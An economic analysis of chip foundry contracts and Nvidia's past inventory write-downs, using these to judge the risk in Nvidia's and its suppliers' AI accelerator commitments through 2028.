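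Some advanced factories also had spare capacity. In mid-2022, TrendForce expected TSMC's 5- and 4-nanometre processes to stay nearly full, helped by steady orders for servers and AI chips, according to TechPowerUp. But it later expected Samsung's advanced lines to run at only about 60% of capacity through 2023, because Samsung had lost customers and found no large new ones. Buyers of accelerators faced a shortage of advanced packaging at TSMC that year, which Samsung's spare wafer capacity did not relieve.

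### What the contracts promised

When GlobalFoundries went public in late 2021, customers had committed to buy about $20 billion of chips over the lifetime of their long-term agreements. More than $10 billion of that was for 2022 and 2023, equal to about two thirds of the company's revenue in those years. Customers had also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in advances and reservation fees. By comparison, TSMC held $23 million in customer deposits at the end of 2003.

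The agreements required customers to buy a minimum each year, and sometimes each quarter, at agreed prices, and GlobalFoundries owed them large penalties if it failed to supply the chips. Its agreement with the chip designer AMD covered about $2.1 billion of wafers from 2022 to 2025, according to GlobalFoundries. The version AMD published, with the sensitive numbers removed, provides for reserved capacity and a minimum purchase each year, as well as advance payments. Even carmakers, which had rarely made such deals, signed supply contracts with TSMC, UMC and Vanguard for 2022 and 2023, according to DIGITIMES's *Taiwan foundries strike 2022, 2023 orders for automotive chips*.

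Foundries treated the contracts as a reason to build. UMC (2022) told investors that the contracts gave it the confidence to add capacity and would help it through a downturn.

An advance payment protects a foundry only against a moderate fall in the value of its chips. At GlobalFoundries, advances and fees came to about an eighth of the total commitment. Suppose a customer has committed to buy $100 of chips and has paid $12.50 in advance. If the chips' value to the customer then falls to $80, it would do better to lose the advance than to pay the remaining $87.50, unless the minimum-purchase clause or its need for future supply makes walking away too costly.

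### What happened to them

By July 2022 chip designers were already wondering whether to honour their foundry agreements, according to DIGITIMES. But the contracts seemed to work at first. Vanguard expected its contracts to support sales through 2023, and Qualcomm, the phone-chip designer, extended its agreement with GlobalFoundries to 2028, according to TrendForce's report in TechPowerUp. DIGITIMES's *News tagged fabless* (2022) reported that in December designers expected foundries, especially smaller ones, to become more flexible on contract prices.

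Some chip designers paid to end their foundry agreements early. Himax, a Taiwanese designer of display chips, ended several expensive agreements in the second quarter of 2023. Its gross margin fell from 28.1% to 21.7% that quarter, mainly because of the one-time cost and price cuts to clear old stock, then rose to 31.4% the next quarter (Himax, 2023). On revenue of $235 million, those margins suggest that ending the agreements cost Himax at most about $15 million to $23 million. That seems to have been a sensible trade, since Himax was stuck with shortage-era prices for chips whose own prices were falling. Vanchip, a Chinese designer of phone chips, reportedly agreed to pay UMC just $4 million to end its capacity agreement (Shen, *Vanchip reportedly to pay US$4 million to end contract with UMC*).

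Renegotiation seems to have been more common, at least at GlobalFoundries, which has disclosed the most. According to its *2023 Annual Report of Form 20 F* (2024), some customers got more time to buy the same number of wafers, and others got lower prices or smaller volumes. Some also paid for capacity they had reserved but did not use. The company booked about $79 million of revenue from customers' changes to their contracted volumes in the last quarter of 2023. It booked another $82 million in the first quarter of 2024, according to Insider Monkey's *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Inc. (NASDAQ:GFS) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024).

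These payments were useful but small compared with the value of the idle capacity. In the first quarter of 2024, GlobalFoundries shipped about 463,000 wafers at roughly $2,800 each, excluding the payments, and used a little under three quarters of its capacity. At that price, the idle capacity could have produced about $480 million more in wafers, about six times what customers paid. Not all of that capacity was under contract, so the comparison is a better measure of the company's overall protection than of how strictly it enforced each agreement. The payments mattered more for profit because they cost almost nothing to earn. Without them, the company's gross margin that quarter would have been about 22% instead of 26%.

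The contracts probably helped GlobalFoundries through 2023. It shipped 11% fewer wafers than in 2022, and utilisation fell from 101% to 81%, but the average price per wafer was flat and operating profit fell only from $1.17 billion to $1.13 billion. UMC had made a loss in 2001, but more than half its capacity was idle that year. Lower costs also helped GlobalFoundries. It had sold a factory in New York State, which removed $347 million, and employee-related production costs fell by another $107 million.

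Its customers also depended on it for reasons that had little to do with the contracts. About 62% of the wafers it shipped were for products that customers could not move to another foundry without a major redesign. A customer in that position has good reason to negotiate, because it will need the same foundry again. Suppliers of more standard processes have less of this protection.

At the end of 2023, GlobalFoundries still put its customers' commitments at about $20 billion. Like the 2021 figure, this was a total over the life of the agreements, so it does not show how much customers had left to buy. It also included newer deals, such as one with Infineon for car chips. The company said customers had become less willing to sign these agreements now that chips were easy to get, and it expected more requests to change them in 2024. By May 2024, car-chip customers also had high stocks, about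 two years after demand for consumer electronics had started to fall.

The contracts did not stop GlobalFoundries from building too much. Its shipment and utilisation figures imply that capacity grew about 11% in 2023. Without that growth, it would have used about 90% of its capacity instead of 81%. It cut capital spending from roughly $3.1 billion in 2022 to $1.8 billion in 2023, and planned only $700 million for 2024. GlobalFoundries had also made similar bargains as a buyer. To get good prices, it had bought raw wafers before its customers needed them, and its agreement with Soitec of France, its main supplier of specialised wafers, required minimum purchases.

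## Three sudden losses of demand at Nvidia: 2018, 2022 and 2025

Nvidia was the buyer in contracts like these. It owns no factories, so it orders chips, memory and packaging months ahead, and it bears the loss if its customers stop buying before the parts arrive. That happened three times between 2018 and 2025. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
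| Buyers lost | Cryptocurrency miners | Gamers and miners | Chinese buyers of one chip |
| Inventory beforehand | 1.42 | 3.16 | 10.1 |
| Purchase commitments beforehand | 1.56 | 9.59 | – |
| Fall in quarterly revenue | 31% | 28% | none |
| Largest charge in one quarter | 0.13 | 1.34 | 4.5 |
| Charge as a share of that quarter's revenue | 6% | 20% | 10% |
| Quarters until revenue passed its old level | more than 4 | 5 | – |

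### 2018: the miners leave

The GPUs in gaming cards can also mine cryptocurrency, which means doing huge numbers of calculations to earn new coins. Miners bought many cards while coin prices were high. When prices collapsed in 2018, they stopped buying and resold some of their cards, which left card makers, distributors and retailers (known in the industry as the channel) with too much stock.

The drop in demand did not show in Nvidia's revenue at first, because Nvidia records a sale when distributors and other resellers (the "channel") buy its products, even if gamers never buy them. In November Nvidia (2018) reported quarterly revenue of $3.18 billion, up 2%, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned of "excess channel inventory post the crypto-currency boom". Nvidia's own inventory had grown 78% since January.

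Huang had expected card prices to fall and bring in more gamers. Prices fell too slowly, so Nvidia stopped selling the overstocked chips for a quarter to let retailers clear them, according to Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips*. Nvidia forecast that revenue would fall by about $480 million. It fell by $976 million, or 31%, and gaming revenue fell 46%, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results*.

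Crypto miners were only one cause of the fall in Nvidia's gaming revenue. In the *NVDA Q4 2019 Earnings Call*, finance chief Colette Kress listed leftover stock from the crypto boom as the first of three reasons. Lower sales of processors for game consoles probably explain up to a fifth of the fall.

The charge was small, at $128 million for surplus memory, circuit boards and other components, but revenue recovered slowly. It was $2.22 billion in the quarter to April 2019, and Nvidia (2019) reported $3.01 billion for the quarter to October, still 5% less than a year earlier.

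### 2022: gaming demand falls

Nvidia went into its next slump with record sales. Revenue in the quarter to 1 May 2022 was $8.29 billion, 46% more than a year earlier, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*. (Its financial year ends in January, so fiscal 2023 mostly covers 2022.) Purchase commitments had grown much faster, from $3.46 billion to $9.59 billion, because suppliers' lead times had lengthened. Nvidia had also paid suppliers $3.06 billion in advance.

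Nvidia expected revenue of $8.10 billion for the quarter ending in July 2022. On 8 August it warned that the figure would be about $6.70 billion (Nvidia, 2022). Gaming revenue had fallen 44% from the previous quarter, from $3.62 billion to $2.04 billion, which accounted for almost all of the quarter-on-quarter drop in total revenue.

Nvidia could not quantify how much of this came from mining, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*. Ethereum, the main cryptocurrency mined with GPUs, ended mining in September 2022, after the quarter in which Nvidia took its $1.34 billion charge. Coin prices had already fallen by then, and miners may have stopped buying cards because they expected mining to end. In *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results*, analysts at GfxSpeak said Nvidia had misread the crypto market for the second time, though they thought other products were overstocked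 too.

Sales of Nvidia's workstation chips suggest that an inventory correction could severely reduce revenue even without a fall in demand from miners. Designers and engineers use these chips, and miners had little reason to buy them. Yet Jon Peddie Research reports that revenue from them fell 60% in the quarter to October 2022, as Nvidia shipped less so that its partners could clear their stock. The correction was part of that year's wider glut in PC and phone chips.

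Nvidia's total revenue fell a further 12% that quarter, to $5.93 billion (Nvidia, 2022), and it set aside another $702 million for surplus inventory (Game Industry Library). Revenue recovered to $7.19 billion in the quarter to April 2023 (Nvidia, *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*) and jumped to $13.51 billion in the next (Nvidia, 2023). Most of that jump came from AI customers rather than returning gamers, so the quick recovery is little guide to how long a slump in Nvidia's main market would last.

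### April 2025: the H20 loses its market

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI accelerator, to be weak enough to sell in China under US export rules. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to export the chip there. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule changed, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus inventory and purchase obligations (Nvidia, 2025).

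Nvidia had no time to sell its stock before the rule took effect. The company said in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and that the chip had no market outside China. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter, according to Alpha Spread. The charge equaled about 60% of the $7.1 billion of H20s that Nvidia would otherwise have sold in the first quarter.

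An American cloud company could in principle have used the chips, but Matthew Bryson, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities, told Fortune (2025) that everyone outside China would choose something better, and that selling H20s cheaply could take sales from Nvidia's better chips. Nvidia found other uses for about $1 billion of materials, which reduced the charge from an expected $5.5 billion. It reversed $180 million of the charge the next quarter, presumably because it had found a use or a buyer for a little more of the stock.

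Nvidia's total revenue still rose 12% to $44.1 billion in the quarter of the charge, then to $46.7 billion and $57.0 billion in the next two quarters, according to Nvidia (2025). Excluding the H20, revenue in the quarter of the charge was $39.5 billion, so sales of other products rose by as much as $7.2 billion in the following quarter. Other customers were short of accelerators and bought nearly everything else Nvidia could make. They did not want H20s, but their orders gave Nvidia a use for the factory capacity that future H20s would have needed.

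### How supplier orders turn into write-downs

Suppose a chip designer sells 100 chips a quarter at $100 each and pays its suppliers $40 per chip. It has 100 chips in stock and has ordered enough for the next three quarters, for a total of 400. Sales then fall by half, and a new generation will make the chip unsaleable in a year. The designer can sell only 200 chips before then. The 200 left over cost $8,000, or 80% of its former quarterly revenue. If it had ordered only one quarter ahead, it would have had 200 chips and could have sold them all.

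The loss appears suddenly because accounting rules require a chip designer to recognise it as soon as it expects a surplus, even on chips that its suppliers have not made yet. Nvidia's 2022 charge consisted of $650 million for purchase obligations and penalties, $570 million for inventory it already held, and $122 million for warranties. The penalties covered cancelled orders and supplier capacity that Nvidia had reserved but would not use.

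The length of Nvidia's commitments affected the size of its inventory charges. In October 2018, its inventory and purchase commitments together equalled about 2.4 quarters of its cost of sales. By May 2022, they equalled 4.5 quarters. Revenue fell by a similar percentage in the two slumps, but the inventory charge rose from 10% of a quarter's cost of sales to 43%. Lead times may not explain the whole difference, because other things had also changed, including the product mix.

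Nvidia's purchase commitments were also harder to reduce in 2022 than in 2018. In 2018 they fell 42% in one quarter, to $912 million, as Nvidia took deliveries and placed fewer new orders. In 2022 they fell only 4% in the quarter when Nvidia took the charge. They were still $7.27 billion in April 2023, according to Nvidia's *Q1FY24 CFO Commentary*, and inventory was nearly 50% larger than before the slump. Kress blamed the charges on long-term commitments Nvidia had made during severe component shortages. Foundries had used the same kind of agreements to protect themselves, and these agreements moved some of the cost of the bust from suppliers to Nvidia.

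Nvidia soon raised its commitments again. By July 2023 they had reached $11.15 billion, more than before the 2022 slump, and Nvidia attributed the increase largely to data-centre products. This time there was enough demand to match them. Nvidia's commitments in 2026 are far larger still.

### Why used chips make a slump worse

Miners who stop mining can resell their GPUs, which can reduce sales of new ones. Suppose gamers buy 100 new cards a quarter and miners buy 25. If the miners only stop buying, sales fall 20%, from 125 to 100. If they also resell 50 old cards over the next two quarters, and each replaces the sale of a new one, sales fall 40%, to 75 a quarter. This leaves the chip designer with more unsold stock to write down.

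The real effect is smaller, because some people who buy a cheap used card would never have bought a new one. It is also temporary, since sales of new cards recover once the used ones are sold. Nvidia emphasised unsold new cards when it explained the 2018 slump, so resale was probably the lesser problem then. But used cards are particularly hard to plan for, because Nvidia can see its own stock and ask distributors about theirs, but it does not know how many cards miners own or when they will sell them.

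If a cloud company failed, its AI accelerators could return to the market in a similar way. Unlike gaming cards, accelerators need a data centre, so their new owner would often leave them in place and rent them out cheaply. This would reduce orders for new ones.

### How much this says about AI demand

Nvidia relied much less on data centres in 2018 than it does now. Just before the slump, they provided 25% of its revenue, while gaming provided 55%. Data-centre revenue fell 14%, or $113 million, in the quarter to January 2019, which Nvidia described as a broad slowdown across its customers. Cloud companies were cutting their memory orders at the same time. This small drop is the closest precedent for a pullback by cloud customers.

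The 2022 slump is relevant to AI chips because it also affected Nvidia's data-centre business. Data-centre revenue hardly grew for two quarters, rising from $3.75 billion to $3.81 billion and then $3.83 billion. The $3.81 billion included $287 million for orders that customers had originally scheduled mainly for the next quarter, though supply problems delayed some other orders. Nvidia said its inventory charge related mainly to data-centre and gaming products, even though data-centre sales were 61% higher than a year earlier. The company had evidently ordered supply for faster growth. A supplier can therefore take a large write-down on a product whose sales are still rising, if those sales grow more slowly than it planned.

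In the H20 episode, Nvidia lost all demand for one product while almost every other large buyer wanted more accelerators. In November 2025 Huang said cloud GPUs were sold out. If the large AI customers all cut back at once, Nvidia would have nobody to take the capacity they gave up, and reusing parts in another accelerator would not help much.

None of the three shocks hit AI demand as a whole, and Nvidia now depends far more heavily on that demand. Data centres brought in $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, or 90% of Nvidia's revenue. A 46% fall in data-centre revenue, like the one in gaming in 2018, would have reduced Nvidia's revenue by about $24 billion in one quarter, when all its other businesses brought in less than $6 billion.

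## The expansion of AI accelerator supply, 2023–2026

Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, from $51.2 billion to $107.6 billion. Its supply commitments, the payments it has promised suppliers for future components and capacity, grew much faster, from $50.3 billion to $390 billion. Nvidia and TSMC both report more demand than they can meet. But customers told foundries much the same in 2000 and 2021, and some of the largest additions to capacity will not open until 2028.

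### A shortage that keeps moving

Advanced packaging was the scarcest input in 2023. By November 2025, Nvidia cited power, financing, memory and foundry capacity as constraints, according to VectorShift. By August 2026, memory was the biggest problem. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027, according to FactSet's transcript, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

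In October TSMC said demand for its most advanced processes was very strong and chipmaking machines were hard to get, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. In November Nvidia announced agreements to expand the supply of substrates, the small wiring boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the computer. Kinsus of Taiwan plans to raise the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Nvidia is also adding packaging capacity at Amkor and SPIL, so packaging is probably still in short supply.

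Power takes the longest to arrange. Huang said in August that customers often have to secure land, electricity and a building two or three years before they can install anything.

In the same call, Nvidia gave its first revenue forecast for a full year ahead. Huang said that customers, suppliers and shareholders were all committing a lot of money and should have the same information. Sharing a forecast should reduce the guesswork that causes the bullwhip effect, but it also means that makers of memory, wafers, substrates and packaging are all building capacity to meet the same forecast. If it is too high, they will probably all have too much capacity at once.

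### Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028

Nvidia first predicted that revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Analysts had expected 44%, according to Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*. In November the company raised its forecast to 75%. Kress repeated it on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). (Huang had resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him ten days later.)

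For the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). That would bring the fiscal year to

$$81.6 + 96.2 + 115.8 + 130.0 \approx \$424 \text{ billion},$$

and 75% growth would take fiscal 2028 to about $741 billion, an average of $185 billion a quarter.

Sales would have to grow faster to reach that. Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter is 12% above October-quarter revenue, but the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly sales would rise only about 4%. Revenue would then need to grow about 15% in each quarter of fiscal 2028. Nvidia beat its October forecast by 7%, so the January forecast may be cautious. The company says supply is limiting its sales and expects a bottleneck until at least January 2028.

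Some of the growth will come from higher prices. Nvidia has arranged price increases that take effect at the start of fiscal 2028. It also now sells more equipment for each data centre. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data-centre power at $25 billion for Blackwell, its previous generation of accelerators, and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which it began shipping in August. At the Blackwell rate, this year's data-centre sales of about $390 billion would equip roughly 16 gigawatts. Next year's sales of about $690 billion would equip 17 if customers bought only Vera Rubin. The actual increase in gigawatts will be larger, because some customers will still buy Blackwell and not all will buy the full range of equipment. But the electricity needed for new Nvidia systems should grow much more slowly than Nvidia's revenue.

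The computing power from those systems should grow much faster than either. In one industry benchmark, Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) per watt as the previous generation, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November call. Gains in everyday use may be much smaller. Even with a threefold gain, buyers would have to find much more work for their machines than the rise in their spending suggests. Telecom carriers had a similar problem when optics improved.

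### Who has promised to buy

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is installing another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028. Nvidia estimates that 1.5 million GPUs at a planned site in Ohio would bring it $150–200 billion. If AWS pays similar prices, its purchases would total $200–270 billion, or at least $25 billion a quarter on average. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments cover about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems through 2030. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that every major hyperscaler had placed purchase orders for the company's Vera Rubin systems.

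It is hard to tell how binding these promises are. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives the total Nvidia has promised its suppliers, but not the total customers must buy from Nvidia. A "planned commitment" from OpenAI is presumably weaker than a purchase order from AWS.

Nvidia's claim that demand exceeds supply rests partly on customers' forecasts. In August those forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, while supply allowed growth of 70%. If fiscal 2027 sales are 100, customers were asking for 200 and Nvidia could deliver 170. If customers had overstated their needs by 18%, they would really need about 170 (200 ÷ 1.18), and there would be no shortage. Nvidia now expects to deliver 175, so an overstatement of 14% would be enough to eliminate the shortage.

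That is modest compared with the double ordering in some past shortages. The AI shortage may still be real, since Huang said demand without supply limits would be "a lot higher" than the forecast. But Nvidia would need to know its customers' true needs to within about 15% to be sure demand exceeds supply.

### How far ahead Nvidia has committed

The table compares Nvidia's supply commitments with its cost of sales, roughly what it spends on the products it sells in a quarter. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The October 2025 figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*. The April 2026 costs and inventory come from its *Form 8-K* (2026), and the July figures from its commentary for that quarter. The October 2026 commitments come from Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and the inventory from Insider's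 *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026).

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of sales | Commitments ÷ cost | Inventory | Both ÷ cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 15.2 | 3.3 | 19.8 | 4.6 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 20.5 | 5.8 | 25.8 | 7.1 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 24.1 | 11.6 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 29.2 | 13.4 | 39.7 | 14.7 |

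The last cost figure comes from Nvidia's reported gross margin of 74.8%, which leaves 25.2% of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or $29.2 billion, as cost. Commitments of $390 billion equal 13.4 quarters of cost at October's rate. Commitments and inventory together equaled 2.4 quarters of cost before Nvidia's 2018 slump and 4.5 before its 2022 slump. They were back at the 2022 level in October 2025 and have since more than tripled.

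Nvidia changed its wording from "total supply-related commitments" in October 2025 to "supply and capacity" in July 2026, but it seems to be measuring the same thing. In both years it listed its agreements to rent cloud services separately, so those do not explain the rise. Hudson Labs, which compares companies' filings, attributes the July jump to long-term agreements for data-centre infrastructure, memory and manufacturing facilities. Some of the money may therefore pay for suppliers' capacity rather than parts, in which case simply comparing the commitments with cost of sales would overstate how many chips Nvidia has ordered. Shilov also reports a total of $540 billion, but that includes commitments to customers, so it is not comparable with the figures above.

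### Allowing for growth and dearer memory

A fast-growing company will use up its commitments sooner than it would if its costs stayed at last quarter's level. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71 to 72% in the January quarter, so its cost of sales should be about $37 billion. For fiscal 2028 it expects a margin of 72 to 73%, which implies a cost of sales of about $204 billion on revenue of $741 billion, or $51 billion a quarter. Those five quarters would use $241 billion of the $390 billion in commitments. At $51 billion a quarter, the remaining $149 billion would last another 2.9 quarters, for a total of about eight.

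| Sales after October 2026 | Quarters of cost covered by $390 billion |
| --- | --- |
| Stay at October's level | 13.4 |
| Stay at the level forecast for January | 10.5 |
| Grow 44% in fiscal 2028, then stay at that year's average | 9.4 |
| Grow 75% in fiscal 2028, then stay at that year's average | 7.9 |

The same method makes the October 2025 commitments look smaller too. They totaled $50.3 billion, enough to cover Nvidia's $37.5 billion of costs in the next two quarters and about half of its costs in the third, or about 2.5 quarters in all. If Nvidia had still been ordering 2.5 quarters ahead in October 2026, its commitments would have been about $114 billion. Fast growth therefore explains well under half of the $390 billion. The other $275 billion or so comes mainly from committing further ahead.

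Higher memory prices also raise the total without adding chips. The calculation already accounts for much of this effect, because Nvidia's margin forecast includes the higher prices. But prices may rise further in the later years of the contracts, in which case $390 billion would cover fewer quarters than the table shows.

### The July schedule

Nvidia's July commentary divides the $279 billion by the fiscal year in which payment falls due.

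| Fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments ($bn) |
| --- | --- |
| Rest of 2027 (August 2026 to January 2027) | 92 |
| 2028 | 87 |
| 2029 | 88 |
| 2030 | 6 |
| 2031 | 5 |
| 2032 and later | 1 |

In the first period, Nvidia had committed to pay $92 billion, although its cost of sales should be only about $66 billion. The difference presumably pays for inventory for fiscal 2028. Nvidia had committed another $87 billion for that year, or 43% of the $204 billion it would need. So in July it could still respond to weaker demand by not ordering the other 57%.

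The commitments for fiscal 2029 are riskier, because Nvidia has given no revenue forecast for that year. They are also probably mostly for memory, since the $160 billion increase in the July quarter was mainly for memory and few other parts need ordering so early. If memory makes up half the cost of Nvidia's products, the company would need $102 billion of it a year at fiscal 2028's volume and prices. If the whole $88 billion for fiscal 2029 is for memory, a fall in shipments of more than 14% from fiscal 2028's level would leave Nvidia with memory it cannot use, even though $88 billion is less than half of its total annual costs.

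Nvidia's commitments rose by another $111 billion between July and October, again mainly for memory. Kress said the supply agreements extend through the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). If a large part of the new commitments also falls due in fiscal 2029, Nvidia may need sales to keep growing that year just to use the memory it has promised to buy.

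Nvidia could absorb a much larger write-down now than in 2022. That year it took a charge of $1.22 billion for inventory and purchase obligations, just under 10% of its inventory and commitments before the slump. The same share of today's $430 billion in inventory and commitments would be about $41 billion. This estimate is crude, since memory may keep its value better or worse than the parts Nvidia wrote off in 2022. But $41 billion is only a little over half of Nvidia's $77.5 billion operating profit in the October quarter, so an inventory write-down alone would be unlikely to endanger the company. Its suppliers would be at greater risk because Nvidia would stop placing some orders.

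### TSMC's own checks on demand

TSMC said on 15 October 2026 that it saw no sign of weaker demand for chips and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. But shares in Samsung, SK hynix and several Japanese technology companies fell sharply that day because investors were concerned about interest rates and how AI companies would pay for their data centres.

TSMC kept its plan to spend $60–64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, about twice what it spent in 2023, and expects to spend far more in future. This year's spending is about a third of annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with 62% of revenue in 2000. The lower share is mildly reassuring, although Hutcheson found that excess spending is a poor predictor of downturns.

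TSMC also said that its total capacity had historically grown by about 5 to 9% a year. Capacity in its most advanced processes, which AI accelerators need, could grow much faster because TSMC plans to put most of the new capacity there. If those processes make up a quarter of its capacity and receive all of an 8% increase in the total, their capacity grows 32%. In a slump, the idle lines would probably be TSMC's newest and most expensive, whereas in 2001 most of its surplus was in older processes.

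TSMC's confidence alone is weak evidence, since the company was also confident in October 2000, shortly before its orders collapsed. This time TSMC says its planners look beyond orders to cloud companies' capital spending and finances, the construction of their data centres and the power available to them. It has also sent a team to the United States to look at power supply and data-centre development. According to 박, TSMC still estimates that demand exceeds supply after allowing for these factors.

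These checks could catch double ordering. For example, a cloud company might plan one 1-gigawatt data centre and be undecided between Nvidia's accelerators, AMD's and a chip of its own design. Each of the three design teams could ask TSMC for enough wafers to fill the whole building. TSMC would see 3 gigawatts of demand, but its survey team would find only one building and one grid connection. Because TSMC makes chips for all three, it can spot duplication that Nvidia or AMD would miss.

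The method can count the same data centre more than once, though. Nvidia says hyperscalers are supplementing their own data centres by renting capacity from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators. A hyperscaler and a neocloud might therefore both include the same machines in their forecasts, and TSMC would have to know about the rental contract to remove the overlap. Developers may also apply for power at several sites when they intend to build at only one.

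Financial checks can fail when every customer depends on the same boom. A company with enthusiastic lenders looks sound until they stop lending. Nvidia itself guarantees some customers' data-centre leases. In 2000 Cisco was growing very fast and had plenty of money, so it would have passed most such checks a few months before its orders collapsed.

The most serious gap is that a survey of buildings can show whether buyers will be able to install the chips, but not much about whether they will earn enough from them to order more. Inspectors visiting the telecom carriers of the late 1990s would have found them digging trenches and laying fibre as planned. TSMC's checks make it less likely that many of the accelerators planned for 2027 reflect duplicate orders, but they are much less useful for judging demand in 2029, when factories the company starts building now will be running.

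When Nvidia decides who gets scarce accelerators, it considers whether a customer has the money and a data centre that is ready, according to AlphaSense. This should discourage inflated orders, because asking for more no longer brings a larger share. But it may encourage customers to exaggerate how soon their data centres will be finished.

### Signs of unused chips

Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, reports that data centres face construction delays, power shortages, slow permits and the possible deferral of hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending. As the title suggests, these problems had not yet reduced demand for chips in early November. The delays may be minor, or buyers may still be taking chips they cannot install.

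Nvidia's inventory shows no clear sign of a surplus. It doubled in a year, but cost of sales nearly doubled too, so inventory rose only from 1.3 to 1.4 quarters of cost of sales. Nvidia was also preparing to ship Vera Rubin, and a product launch normally requires extra parts. These figures exclude accelerators that customers have already bought, as well as parts and unfinished machines held by server manufacturers, so a surplus could build up mainly outside Nvidia's accounts, as it did in 2018.

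Customers are taking longer to pay. They owed Nvidia $40.7 billion in April 2026, $63.1 billion in July and $81 billion in October, equal to 45, 60 and about 64 days of sales. At 45 days of sales, they would have owed about $57 billion in October, so the longer terms amount to roughly $24 billion of extra credit. Nvidia says it offered these terms to financially strong customers with large orders spread over several quarters. A customer that can pay later has less reason to delay delivery of chips when the building that will house them is late. Slower payment may therefore be a sign that customers are storing chips, but it doesn't prove it, since a customer might ask for the same terms while installing every chip immediately.

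Comparing Nvidia's sales with the capacity its customers are bringing into service gives a rough check for hidden stocks of uninstalled equipment. Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. At $25 billion per gigawatt, the extra 5 gigawatts would require $125 billion of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises were about $120 billion in the nine months to October, and perhaps $150 billion over twelve months. Some of that went to banks, carmakers and AI companies building their own data centres. A very large hidden stock across these customer groups therefore seems unlikely, but this comparison could easily miss one worth $10 billion or $20 billion, and the 8 gigawatts is itself a forecast.

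According to Kerravala, the hyperscalers put their first Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. They evidently had space and power for those machines. But Nvidia ships first to the customers who are most ready, so this is weaker evidence that other customers have enough space and power.

Rental prices are better evidence that customers are using the machines already in service. According to AlphaSense, Nvidia's management said some customers had renewed contracts for Hopper, a generation older than Blackwell, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction, and management said cloud providers were using all their Nvidia computing power. If many accelerators in service had no customers, their owners would probably be cutting prices, as the telecom carriers did with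 bandwidth.

But high rents do not rule out a surplus of finished chips, since a shortage of electricity could raise rents while leaving chips in storage. The evidence against a surplus in late 2026 is therefore fairly strong for computing power in service, but weaker for chips not yet installed.

Lost exports to China are another possible, though small, source of unsold chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the October quarter, about 2% of its revenue, and has since stopped shipping them. When it lost sales to China in April 2025, the affected product made up more than a tenth of its quarterly sales.

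### What opens in 2028

Several of the largest projects will start too late to relieve the shortage in 2027.

| Project | Expected date |
| --- | --- |
| First output from Kinsus's new substrate lines for Nvidia | Second half of 2027 |
| Kinsus's additional capacity | Third quarter of 2028 |
| TSMC's A14 process, with 1.4-nanometre technology | 2028 |
| TSMC's additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan | Probably 2028 or later |
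| First data centres at the Ohio site for OpenAI | February 2028 to January 2029 |

The date for the Tainan factory is an estimate. Exyte estimates that designing and building a factory in Taiwan takes about 19 months, so the factory would be finished around May 2028 if TSMC started when it described the plan in October 2026. Chips can then take months to make, so large deliveries before autumn 2028 seem unlikely. TSMC could finish sooner if it had already done some of the work, or later if machines stay scarce.

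A new chip process such as A14 adds less capacity than one might expect from a new factory, because customers usually move some of their designs to it from older lines. If demand stopped growing, this shift could still leave the older lines with spare capacity.

Kinsus's plan to more than triple the capacity it reserves for Nvidia by late 2028 looks large next to Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028. Part of the difference may be because Kinsus is taking business from other suppliers and because larger packages need larger substrates. But if Nvidia's other substrate makers expanded as much, Nvidia would have to more than triple its substrate purchases in about two years to use all that capacity.

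Nvidia's revenue forecast ends in January 2028, before most of this capacity opens. Suppliers building for later dates are relying on the long-term agreements and their own view of demand. Nvidia's management has also mentioned paying some suppliers in advance so that they can expand. These payments would help suppliers build factories they would otherwise hesitate to finance, but Nvidia would bear more of the loss if the factories were not needed.

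## Memory chips in the AI boom, 2025–2026

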